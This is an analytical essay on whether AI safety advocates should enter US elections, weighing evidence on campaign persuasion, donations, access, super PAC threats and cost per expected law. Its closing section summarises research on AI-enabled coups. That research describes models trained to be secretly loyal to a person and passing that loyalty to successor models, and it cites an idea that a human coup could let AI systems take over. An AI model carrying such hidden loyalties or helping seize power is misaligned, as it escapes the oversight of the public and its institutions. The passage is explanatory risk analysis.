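The best evidence on votes comes from field experiments, in which a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and researchers compare them with voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine of their own. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of about zero. From the earlier studies, their best guess was that contact persuades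 one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

Kalla and Broockman attribute this to partisanship. By November, voters know each candidate's party and have already heard as much about the race as they want to remember, so another leaflet rarely gives them a reason to vote against their own party.

Earlier contact often raises support, but the effect fades. Television advertising for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support by about five points, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio in 2016, canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points in late summer. That gain was gone by election day, and the same canvassing had no effect when they repeated it in the autumn.

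There were a few exceptions close to election day. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many of them hadn't known that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights, and the letters moved the vote by about four points. An AI safety group could copy this method against an incumbent who opposes audits. But AI seems to decide very few people's votes, while abortion decides many, so the group would have far fewer people to write to.

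The experiments mostly measure the effect of one extra contact rather than a whole campaign, and few test television advertising. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. Using elections from 2000 to 2018, they found that advertising wins votes, with much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. This finding is hard to reconcile with an effect of exactly zero, but it fits the idea that advertising works best when voters know little about the candidates.

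Better advertisements help a little. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Luke Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 tests that campaigns had run on 617 advertisements with more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements persuaded more people than others, but common theories of persuasion predicted poorly which ones would. Campaigns therefore have to test their advertisements to find the good ones, and the richest campaigns gain most from testing because they can show the best advertisements to more people.

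### Persuading voters in primaries

Kalla and Broockman did find clear effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels, and in ballot measure campaigns. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, a canvass six weeks before the vote raised support for the canvassing group's candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. That was nearly three times the average in other primary experiments, so a typical effect is perhaps four points. A second survey in the last week of the campaign showed a gain of nine points, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero.

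With a four-point effect, canvassers who speak to 10,000 primary voters gain only about 400 votes. That is enough to decide a close race, but it would not have won Carrick Flynn his primary in Oregon.

Campaigns can also increase turnout among people who already support them. In North Carolina in 2016, the same canvassing group that failed to change votes raised turnout by nearly two percentage points. Kalla and Broockman suspect that campaigns spend too little on turnout and too much on persuasion.

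### Why the bigger spender usually wins

Persuasion can be this difficult even though the candidate with more money wins most elections. Suppose there are 100 races and money has no effect on any of them. In 90, everyone knows who will win, and donors who want the winner's goodwill give mostly to the favourite. The other ten are toss-ups, and the candidate with more money wins five of them. The candidate with more money has then won 95 of the 100 races.

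Business PACs do give more to candidates who are more likely to win, while individuals and ideological groups do not, according to evidence cited in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003). The bias can also make spending look less effective than it is. Gary Jacobson found in the 1970s that House incumbents who spent more tended to do worse, because incumbents raise the most money when they are at risk of losing.

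Steven Levitt tried to remove both problems in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994). He compared House races between the same two candidates, whose talent and appeal stayed roughly constant while their spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. His data predate super PACs and cover general elections, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a multimillion-dollar campaign in a primary.

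### Getting a meeting

Donations can matter even if they win no votes, because officials may listen more to people who give. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all from one party, to request a meeting with about a dozen of its members who lived nearby and had donated to campaigns. The emails described the attendees as donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and only as constituents to the other 127.

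| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. The numbers are small, since 12.5 per cent is eight offices and 2.4 per cent is three. Even so, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The result for meetings with the members themselves is less certain, because a gap as large as the one found would arise by chance 7 per cent of the time.

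The emails didn't specify how much the donors had given or to whom. In a plain-language summary, Kalla and Broockman infer that people who give large sums must gain access even more easily. That is likely, though the experiment didn't test it. Some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

The meetings had no visible effect on policy. Nine members signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion from each group of offices, and the bill never came to a vote. Access still has some value to advocates of AI safety legislation, because a chief of staff can help with drafting and the member listens to their advice. Access helps most when the donor has something useful to say, such as how an audit of a frontier model would work.

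### Do contributions buy policy?

If contributions bought favours, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it has funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this using share prices. Strong companies tend to back winners, which would skew a simple comparison, so the researchers focused on races so close that the result was nearly random. They compared companies whose candidate barely won with companies whose candidate barely lost.

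Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that, across 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010, a company's share price rose by an average of 0.05 per cent when a candidate it had donated to won, which could easily be chance. The researchers also followed betting odds in 119 Senate races, to include candidates who were not in close contests, and again found no effect. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, they wrote that they could rule out an average benefit above 0.3 per cent of a company's value.

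Contributions could still be a good investment within that upper limit. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A benefit of 0.3 per cent of its value would be $3 million, or 800 times what it gave. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary contributions don't greatly distort policy in a company's favour, but weaker evidence that they achieve nothing.

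*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) reached a different answer using close special elections. Akey found a gap of 1.7 to 6.8 per cent in value between companies that had backed winners and those that had backed losers. Special elections take place on their own, so a change in share prices is easier to connect to one result than in November, when hundreds of races end on the same night. But there are few special elections, and a handful of unusual companies could produce a large average, so the larger study deserves more weight.

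Ansolabehere and colleagues instead asked why companies spend so little on politics if politics can make them so much, a question the economist Gordon Tullock had raised in 1972. In 2000, candidates and parties raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. By one estimate, $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If such returns were common, every large company would be looking for them, yet 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 didn't have a PAC.

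"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that contributions seldom change votes in Congress. It reviews nearly 40 studies, and in three cases out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support. It also analyses the scores the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members for their votes between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most two points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved the seat's score by more than 30. The effect of contributions disappeared when the paper compared each member only with their own record in other years.

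Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most people donate to campaigns for the same reasons they give to charity. The average individual gift in 2000 was about $115, too little for a donor to expect a subsidy in return. This account fits Marc Andreessen's $12.5 million gift to Leading the Future less well. Studies of roll-call votes also miss much of what a donor might want, such as a committee chair's decision not to schedule a hearing. They mostly measure capped contributions to candidates, whereas an AI company's super PAC can spend $10 million against a single candidate.

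Advocates of audits would probably change votes far more by electing a different person (30 points) than by giving to the person already there (2 points), provided the new member differs on AI. The 30 points are the difference between the parties on business issues, and Democrats and Republicans are less clearly divided over AI.

### What the threat of spending can do

Researchers who count only the campaign money spent may underestimate money's influence, because the threat of spending can also change what legislators do. In their study of access, Kalla and Broockman compare this to a police force that counts only the robberies in which someone fired a shot and concludes that guns hardly matter to robbers. If a legislator drops an AI bill to avoid a super PAC's attack, the spending records won't show it. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan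 model how this could work. A group threatens to fund a legislator's opponent, the legislator gives way, and the group keeps most of its money. That would also help to solve Tullock's puzzle of why interest groups spend so little on politics compared with the value of the policies at stake.

A threat can work even if the legislator thinks it probably won't be carried out. Suppose a House member sees a 5 per cent chance that a super PAC will attack her for sponsoring an audit bill, and believes an attack would lower her chance of renomination by ten points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers her expected chance of renomination by half a point. That is a small drop, but she may gain even less from sponsoring the bill if hardly any voters choose candidates by their position on AI.

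Her risk also depends on how many colleagues join her. A super PAC with $100 million that spends $10 million per target can attack ten members. If 11 members sponsor the bill, nearly all of them can expect an attack, but if 200 do, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being attacked. The threat is therefore greatest for the first few sponsors, and advocates can weaken it by recruiting a large group before anyone goes public.

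Kalla and Broockman (2018) point out that the near-zero effects in general elections suggest legislators should worry about a threat to campaign against them mainly in primaries. But the threat's effect depends on what legislators believe. A defeat like Sherrod Brown's in 2024 can frighten them whatever caused it, and a public failure like Fairshake's against Juliana Stratton makes the next threat less frightening.

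There is no good estimate of how many legislators keep quiet about AI for this reason. The FRONTIER Act had only 11 cosponsors in November, but that could also be because it was new, complicated and being rewritten.

Primary dates offer one way to test whether fear keeps members quiet. A member in a safe seat who has just won her primary is out of danger for nearly two years. If fear matters, members should become more willing to back AI bills after their primaries than colleagues whose primaries are still ahead that same week. When sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, many states had already held their primaries, but Michigan and Florida had not. The bill's eleven cosponsors are too few for a useful comparison, so researchers would also have to count public statements or look at bills in state legislatures.

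An experiment would show more clearly whether fear of campaign spending keeps legislators from supporting AI safety bills. For *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely to have their accuracy questioned in the following months. An AI safety group could ask every House office to cosponsor a bill and send a random half of them the evidence that advertising rarely changes votes in general elections. If more offices in that half cosponsored the bill than in the other, fear of spending had probably been deterring some of them.

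The House is small for such a test. If 10 per cent of offices would sign anyway, an experiment with all 435 could reliably detect only increases of about eight percentage points or more. The country's more than 7,000 state legislators would make a better sample.

### What each dollar or hour buys

The evidence on votes, access and threats favours different ways of giving.

| Route | What it can achieve | Main limit |
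|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | Pays for the candidate's own campaign; may help the donor get a senior meeting | $7,000 per candidate from each donor |
| Super PAC | Advertising on any scale; a threat to opponents | Higher prices and no coordination with the candidate |
| 501(c)(4) | Lobbying and issue advertising, usually without naming donors | Elections can't be its main purpose |
| Volunteering | About two extra voters per 100 conversations, if the North Carolina result holds elsewhere | Time, and finding supporters who might not vote |

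Many people who donate because of AI safety believe that direct contributions to campaigns are far more effective than the alternatives. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an anonymous forum post from October 2025, claims that giving through super PACs or 501(c)(4)s is more than five times worse, except when a campaign is foolish or an outside group is unusually clever. A reply describes this as widely agreed for 501(c)(4)s. Neither gives a calculation or cites a study.

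On television, a candidate's dollar could plausibly be worth five times as much as a super PAC's. Federal law requires stations to sell candidates airtime at the station's lowest rate in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, while super PACs pay market rates. If a super PAC pays three times as much for the same slot, the candidate's advertisement needs to be only 1.7 times as persuasive to be worth five times as much per dollar. The candidate may well manage that, since the campaign knows its own plans and the super PAC has to guess them. Mail and canvassing have no such discount, so the candidate's advantage there is probably smaller.

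The ratio also depends on how much the candidate already has. The first $100,000 pays for staff and makes other donors take the campaign seriously. A gift to a campaign that can already reach every voter several times adds much less, whichever route it takes.

The comparison is partly unfair to 501(c)(4)s. The post wrongly assumes that they can't advocate for a candidate. More importantly, the ratio measures only how much a group helps elect someone. A non-profit that spends its money on keeping the audit clause in a bill may do little for any candidate but more to shape the law than a group that helps elect one. Nobody has measured electoral help and influence on legislation on the same scale.

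Large donors need super PACs because the amount they can give each candidate is capped. Someone with $5 million will run out of promising candidates long before running out of money. Someone with $70,000 can give it all directly to candidates by donating the maximum to ten of them.

### Career costs of donating

Direct contributions put the donor's name in a public database, where anyone hiring for a government post can find it. Even a $5 donation can appear, because the online platforms that process most small gifts report every one. The other routes mostly avoid this drawback.

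*Considerations around career costs of political donations* says the career risk is greatest for the roughly 4,000 political appointees who serve a president directly, because the White House screens them for loyalty. One person reportedly lost an important appointment over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years before. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* cites several people in AI governance who said that donations of less than $10 had ruled out job candidates. These stories are second-hand, and it is hard to know why someone didn't get a job.

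It is illegal to consider donations when hiring most of the government's 2.4 million civil servants. According to the post, the Trump administration probably does so anyway sometimes, mainly for senior jobs. Its guess is that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes a civil service job about 20 per cent harder to get. Donations seem to matter little for technical jobs below leadership level. About 50,000 further jobs now have weaker protection against political screening. Some congressional offices and think tanks also check applicants' donations.

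The 20 per cent is a guess by someone who works in a technical field and had spoken to about seven policy people, who often disagreed with each other. It still helps identify who should worry. Someone with a 3 per cent chance of ever taking a government post would lose 0.6 percentage points, while someone with a 50 per cent chance, such as a researcher already applying to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would lose ten.

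Giving to both parties doesn't cancel the effect. The author thinks a donor who wanted to switch sides would need a convincing story and would have to give the new party about five times as much. Gifts to Republicans seem safer for now, though a later Democratic administration could copy Trump's methods. Being publicly associated with AI safety may already be a bigger obstacle than donations, and the author says it was one under President Biden too.

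The downside for the donor comes mostly from having any donation on record, while the benefit grows with the amount. Stein-Perlman (2025), who reposted the piece on another forum, therefore advised people thinking of giving less than $1,000 to Democrats to consider giving either nothing or more than $1,000. He thinks the good done by large donations far outweighs the personal downside for almost everyone.

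If everyone who understands AI safety avoids donating in order to stay eligible for a government job, the legislators who sponsor audit bills will face the industry's super PACs with few donors of their own. According to the post, between one and five very senior technical people may at some point be needed in government roles of this kind. Even if the number were much higher, most AI researchers who hold back from donating for this reason will never hold such a role.

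## Deciding whether to enter elections

Some supporters of AI safety legislation may decide not to donate to candidates because it could hurt their careers. Others think their movement should mostly stay out of elections, because one seat rarely decides a bill and campaigns reward slogans. Those who want to take part reply that Congress won't pass a strict law until its members fear losing their seats over AI. Much of this debate has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion websites where many participants already accept that AI is dangerous and argue about how to get a law passed.

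### Popular policies that stalled

Kuperman argues in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that Congress does not reliably pass even popular reforms unless its members' re-election depends on them. AI should be harder than most issues, because it is complicated, a rich industry lobbies against regulation, and politicians don't expect software to take their own jobs. Waiting for enough of them to see the danger on their own is therefore unlikely to work. The essay ends with a link to a site promoting Dustin Moskovitz for president, so it is partly a campaign document.

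Kuperman gives three examples of popular policies that stalled: legalising cannabis, ending the embargo on Cuba and banning asbestos. Majorities have favoured legal cannabis since 2013, yet federal law still prohibits it, which is good evidence that Congress can ignore a majority for years. But about half the states have legalised recreational use, beginning with ballot measures in Colorado and Washington in 2012, so supporters got much of what they wanted without Congress.

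New York's experience with cannabis supports Kuperman's case more than the federal experience does. Governor Andrew Cuomo called cannabis a "gateway drug" in 2017. The following year Cynthia Nixon ran against him in the Democratic primary and made legalisation one of her main promises. She lost by a wide margin, but three months later Cuomo announced that he would push for legalisation. Neighbouring states were moving the same way, so her campaign was probably not the only reason.

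In the Cuban case, strong electoral pressure came from supporters of the embargo. Since 1999, more Americans have wanted to end the embargo than to keep it, according to Kuperman. But Cuban American voters who supported it cared far more about the issue, and many of them lived in Florida, then a swing state. Congress wrote the embargo into law in March 1996, weeks after Cuba's air force shot down two small planes flown by an exile group, and President Clinton signed the law in an election year. This shows that committed voters in a swing state can keep a policy in place for decades.

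Asbestos fits the argument worst. Kuperman admits there is no polling on it, and an agency did act early. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. Congress removed that obstacle in 2016 as part of a wider chemicals law, which the House passed by 403 to 12 with the support of the industry's main trade group. The agency banned chrysotile, the type still in use, in 2024. Congress took 25 years to fix the law, but sitting members did it by negotiating a compromise, and the issue did not decide any election.

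Also, Kuperman chose all three examples because the policy stalled. In September 2003, a federal judge ruled that regulators had no authority to run a national do-not-call list for telemarketers. Within two days, Congress voted to restore it, by 412 to 8 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate, although the telemarketing industry had fought the list in court. About 50 million phone numbers were already on the list, so members of Congress could see how many people cared.

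The examples therefore support the claim that legislators respond to people who visibly care about an issue, which is narrower than Kuperman's claim and much the same as the one gun policy supports. That is a reason to organise voters, but it doesn't show that electing champions is the best way to do it.

### Matching the industry's money

Another argument for entering elections is that opponents of regulation will spend on them whatever safety advocates do. Leading the Future plans to continue in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

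Eth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a counterweight to the industry's election spending might have more influence than its size suggests. The industry has copied Fairshake's method of running ads about other subjects to teach politicians to side with it, whatever their voters think. If large donors support both sides, a politician can follow the voters, who mostly want regulation. The first dollars spent in a race also have more effect than later ones, so a smaller budget can offset much of a larger one. On this view, election money mainly changes the behaviour of people already in office.

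*Consider supporting Alex Bores* argues that if the industry defeated Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, other politicians would conclude that regulating AI would end their careers.

Bores's primary defeat gave little support to Eth's theory. Public First spent $15 million to help him, while the industry's Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Money may not have decided the race, since Micah Lasher began as the favourite. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result was an unclear warning to other legislators.

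The case for a counterweight to industry spending was stronger in 2025, when none existed. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts outside spending by safety and populist groups at $44.4 million and by the industry side at $27.9 million. Eth's point about diminishing returns now applies to safety donors too, so their next $10 million should achieve less than their first.

The industry's political spending also prompts people to donate to safety groups. A donor quoted in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* said that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular", and Public First Action's organisers gave Axios the same explanation for their fundraising surge. Safety groups' spending presumably attracts donors to the industry's side too, although it is hard to tell how many would have given anyway.

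Advocates who stay out of elections and only lobby still face richer opponents. Technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *The Influence Machine*, a personal newsletter.

### Preparing for 2028

Some advocates think the movement should contest elections now to be ready for the next presidential race. A party strategist knows which voters are reliable, which can change their minds, and which messages fail. Supporters of AI safety have had little chance to learn any of this, and the presidential race would be a bad place to start because it matters most.

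Seth Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, explains why the 2028 presidential campaign might be the one to enter. Both parties will have open primaries. Herd expects nearly every candidate to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so the primaries are the time to pick a candidate whose caution is sincere. A president can also do a good deal to slow AI development without Congress. In the forecasts Herd considers most careful, much of the chance of transformative AI falls in the 2029–2033 presidential term.

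Readers objected that few primary voters choose a candidate based on AI. Herd conceded this but argued that if AI progress continues, public opinion could shift as abruptly as it did before the Covid lockdowns, and that advocates should be ready. That is reasonable, but it supports preparing for a campaign more than spending heavily on one now. The 2026 elections have also given Public First and its staff much of the practice that advocates said the movement lacked. Presidential primaries remain untested, but people can learn about them by working for candidates who will run anyway.

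### One seat among 535

The simplest argument against entering elections is that a single legislator rarely decides whether a bill passes. Democrats will already have more House votes than they need in January, so one more supporter in a Democratic seat would not change the result of a floor vote. In the Senate, the votes still needed are Republican.

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Eric Neyman (2025) gave other reasons to want a champion in the House. A member whose first priority is AI safety might get $1 billion for it into a $7 trillion budget. He could make other people's AI bills more sensible, since few colleagues would know as much about the subject, and could sponsor a major safety law when the politics allowed. He might also rise to the Senate or the cabinet, and his victory over industry-funded opposition would encourage others.

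These effects take time. By one critic's count, only 14 of the 101 new House members in the Congress that ended in January 2021 were the main sponsors of bills that passed. Even Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, had been in the House for five and a half years when he introduced the FRONTIER Act.

Critics also doubt that a small movement should try to elect its own members. Effective altruists are few and live mostly in Democratic districts, so they would become a minor faction of one party. Every candidate who ran against one of them would also have a reason to attack the movement. Even the Tea Party, a larger conservative movement that helped elect dozens of House Republicans in 2010, failed to achieve its main goal of repealing President Obama's health law.

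The Tea Party was better at stopping bills than at passing them. In June 2014 the House majority leader, Eric Cantor, lost his primary to David Brat, an economics professor who spent about $200,000 and attacked him over immigration. The Senate had passed an immigration bill the year before, and many Republicans took Cantor's defeat as a warning. The House never voted on the bill. Supporters of AI regulation who want to keep Congress from overriding state laws might use elections similarly, because they too would only have to stop a bill.

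The objection to electing a movement's own members applies much more to Carrick Flynn than to Bores, who was an established state legislator. Bores made AI safety his top priority after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and Neyman credits him with passing more bills in his first year than any other first-year legislator. Supporters of entering elections can look for similar politicians, though there are few of them and they will have commitments to other causes.

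### Accuracy and persuasion

Some people who work on AI safety fear that campaigning would damage the movement's thinking. Campaign staff need to win votes, which gives them a reason to exaggerate or leave out inconvenient facts. People who care about honesty may then leave, and officials may trust the movement less when it brings them technical evidence. This would be especially harmful in a field that still has a hard research problem to solve.

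If a super PAC focused on AI safety runs ads about AI, most voters won't care. It may elect an ally by running ads about health care instead, but the voters won't have endorsed AI audits.

Groups that lobby can also be tempted to sacrifice accuracy. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation advertised against Lori Trahan after she and Obernolte published their draft bill in June. The advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings and didn't mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias, but the episode still shows that this can happen when a group tries to influence a sitting member over a bill. Whether they lobby or work in elections, advocates could reduce the danger by publishing only claims they would defend in front of an expert.

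The remaining argument against entry is that advocates can more easily persuade whoever is going to win than get a supporter elected. One of Kuperman's readers illustrated it with invented numbers. Suppose Plan A gives either of two likely presidents a 10 per cent chance of accepting a treaty on superintelligence, while Plan B gives an outsider who already supports the treaty a 1 per cent chance of becoming president. Plan A is then ten times as likely to produce a president who supports the treaty. Betting markets make it plausible that the winner will be one of the leading contenders. A reader of Herd's essay used them to estimate that someone outside the top 10 to 20 had less than a 20 per cent chance of winning in 2028, and pointed out that the front-runners had two years to learn about AI.

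ControlAI's briefings in Britain are some evidence that persuasion works. The totals in Alfour (2026), *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, suggest that up to three in four of the lawmakers it briefed came to support its campaign. But a legislator risks much less by signing a statement than by defying a party or an industry. Another of Herd's readers said that successful politicians have met many groups convinced that their own cause matters more than any other, and have learned to ignore them. He advised advocates to bring examples of real harm instead of predictions.

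Kuperman replied that the two plans are compatible, and that politicians won't take Plan A seriously until they see that voters care. Eth's account of incentives supports this. A lobbyist who can point to money and volunteers in the next primary may get a better hearing than one with only a briefing paper. But a group that spends money to defeat a member and fails has probably lost access to that member. Even if the plans can help each other, a movement with limited money has to decide how much to spend on each.

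### What an additional law would cost

The routes can be compared by their cost per expected law, which is the cost of an effort divided by the amount it raises a bill's chance of becoming law. If $2 million of lobbying raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points, the cost per expected law is $1 billion, because 500 such efforts would produce one additional law on average. Nobody would run 500 lobbying campaigns on one bill, so the figure is useful only for ranking the options.

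An election campaign has two steps:

cost per expected law = cost of campaign ÷ (increase in the champion's chance of winning × increase in the bill's chance if the champion wins)

Suppose a $10 million campaign raises a champion's chance of winning by 5 points, and having the champion in office raises the bill's chance of passing by 1 point. The campaign then raises the bill's chance by 0.05 points, so campaigning would cost $20 billion per expected law, 20 times as much as lobbying. If both increases were 10 points instead, campaigning and lobbying would cost the same. All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an AI bill.

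Neyman's estimate for Bores is a rare published attempt at the first step. He expected about 90,000 votes in the primary and estimated a 1.6 per cent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000. He assumed that an extra vote would cost $300, though he admitted that he had no good source for that figure. At that price, $300,000 would win 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which is about $190,000 per point. Money given on the first day of a campaign also wins endorsements and discourages rivals, so he counted it as worth 2.5 times as much as later money. After allowing 10 per cent for the industry spending it would provoke, he arrived at $85,000 per point.

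| Illustrative case | Cost | Increase in the bill's chance | Cost per expected law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | $2 million | 0.2 points | $1 billion |
| Campaign: champion gains 5 points and is worth 1 point to the bill | $10 million | 0.05 points | $20 billion |
| Campaign: champion gains 10 points and is worth 10 points to the bill | $10 million | 1 point | $1 billion |
| First-day gifts at Neyman's price, champion worth 1 point to the bill | $85,000 | 0.01 points | $850 million |

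At the price Neyman estimated, early donations to a candidate are a slightly better use of money than lobbying. But Neyman warned that the estimate covered only a little extra money. At the same price, Public First's $15 million would have bought Bores 176 percentage points, which is impossible. Donating to a candidate can therefore be an excellent use of the first few hundred thousand dollars but a poor use of the tenth million.

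Neyman thought that giving to Bores was two or three times better than any other political option he knew of. He ranked building relationships with existing members of Congress second, so even a strong supporter of entering elections thought persuasion was better than most election campaigns.

### Several bills, counterspending and a deadline

The $20 billion figure counts only one bill, but a champion can work on several. If five bills in a term each became 1 percentage point more likely to pass, the cost per expected law would fall to $4 billion, though five minor laws may be worth less than one good one. Lobbyists' relationships also last beyond one bill, so lobbying deserves some of the same credit.

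Counterspending raises the cost of passing a law through elections. If it cut the champion's gain from 5 points to 2, an expected law would cost $50 billion. Neyman had guessed that if fundraising for Bores drew in an industry super PAC, the PAC would spend about $2 million, but Leading the Future spent four times that. Opponents also resist lobbying, but if they halved its effect, the cost per expected law would rise only to $2 billion.

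Except through special elections, money spent on congressional campaigns now will produce no new members before January 2029. If a law must pass by the end of 2028 to do any good, a new seat is worth almost nothing. If there is an even chance that a later law would still help, the campaign's cost per expected useful law is double what it would be if a later law were certain to help.

| Change to the $10 million campaign | Cost per expected law |
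|---|---|
| None | $20 billion |
| Champion helps five bills equally | $4 billion |
| Counterspending cuts the gain from 5 points to 2 | $50 billion |
| Even chance that the law would come too late | $40 billion |
| All three | $20 billion |

The evidence on the deadline is mixed. Herd's forecasts would make 2028 the ideal election to influence. But *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled within a year, largely because AI sped up the company's own work. If this acceleration continues, decisions made in 2027 may matter more, and the officials who will make them already hold their seats or have just won them. State elections offer a slightly earlier chance, since Virginia and New Jersey choose legislators in November 2027.

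A short deadline does less damage to Eth's version of the argument. A House member who expects a primary in spring 2028 may change position in 2027 because of money that nobody has spent yet. Fear of the voters themselves is probably weaker. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll cited by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

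This effect on other legislators could matter more than winning the seat. In the basic example, the campaign directly raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. If it also reassured sitting members and so raised the chance by another half a point, the cost per expected law would drop from $20 billion to $1.8 billion. If it instead made AI look politically risky and so lowered the chance by 0.05 points, the two effects would cancel out. Leicht thinks this second effect is real, and writes that heavy spending led some candidates to avoid the subject and congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a stand. He wrote that before November, when dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry.

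The most important input is the campaign's effect on the bill's chances, through the champion and through everyone who watches the race. Doubling any input has the same effect on the result, but the others vary less. Advocates know roughly what a campaign costs, and past elections give some idea of how spending affects a candidate's chances. A champion could add almost nothing to the bill's chances if they are a new member whom the Senate ignores, or several percentage points if they bring Republican votes.

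In the earlier forecast for a bill like Trahan's, making House passage certain raised the bill's overall chance by only about 3 points, so a new House champion could not plausibly add 10. Doubling the chance that the president would accept the bill added about 11 points. The presidency is the only office where a change of mind could add that much, but a $10 million campaign would hardly affect who wins it. Persuading several presidential front-runners before they settle their positions looks like a better use of the money.

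### Who should enter

**Donors** have the best case for entering elections when they can give early and directly to a candidate with a real record on AI who is in a close primary for a safe seat. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give this way. The case looks weaker for donors with millions to spend, because that money has to go through a super PAC, and for donors who expect the decisive choices to be made before 2029. Both should usually fund lobbying first. Leicht also suggests that donors announce early which policies they would support, so that candidates and organisations have time to respond.

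An organisation should stay out of elections if its influence depends on access to both parties, and a charity must stay out. Entering makes more sense for a group that already lobbies on a large scale, because electoral pressure multiplies the effect of lobbying and is worth little without it. Suppose the effect of lobbying is proportional to spending, and $10 million raises a bill's chance of passing by 1 percentage point. For a group already spending that much, another $10 million would achieve as much in elections as in lobbying if it roughly doubled the effect of the group's existing lobbying. For a group that spends $2 million on lobbying, the same election spending would have to increase that effect almost sixfold. Entering elections also suits groups that mainly want to prevent something, such as preemption of state laws.

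The comparison in dollars matters less for a **volunteer**, who can't easily turn spare time into money for lobbying. If 100 conversations with a candidate's supporters bring two extra people to the polls, they are worth about $600 of advertising at Neyman's price per vote, or $30 an hour at five conversations an hour. Having these conversations is a good use of time in a close primary nearby, but not in a race where the favourite leads by 20 points. Volunteers whose own representative is undecided about a bill can probably do more by calling the office and getting their neighbours to call too.

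## Whether to choose candidates on democratic threats as well

Some advocates think donors and volunteers should choose candidates who will defend free elections, independent courts and limits on the president's power, as well as support an audit law. They fear that someone could use AI to seize power, and they doubt that safety rules can work in a country whose officials ignore judges. Others answer that requiring candidates to meet both conditions would drive away Republicans whose votes advocates need to pass an AI law.

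### How AI could replace a coup's helpers

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes the danger that AI could help people seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the networks running, and any of them can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly, and 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to lift it.

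If AI systems flew the drones, analysed the intelligence and ran the government offices, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people. A president could openly deploy systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to a particular person or group, and the model could pass that loyalty on to successors it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else could respond.

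Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so this argument draws on how earlier coups failed. It assumes that AI will be able to do the work of soldiers and officials, which it mostly can't do now, and that the plotters' opponents won't have systems as good as theirs.

A participant in an online discussion of the report thought that a coup by people could also help AI systems take over for themselves. Plotters who rely on AI to overpower everyone else can't easily use people to control it. If so, someone who worries only about losing control of AI still has a reason to prevent human coups.

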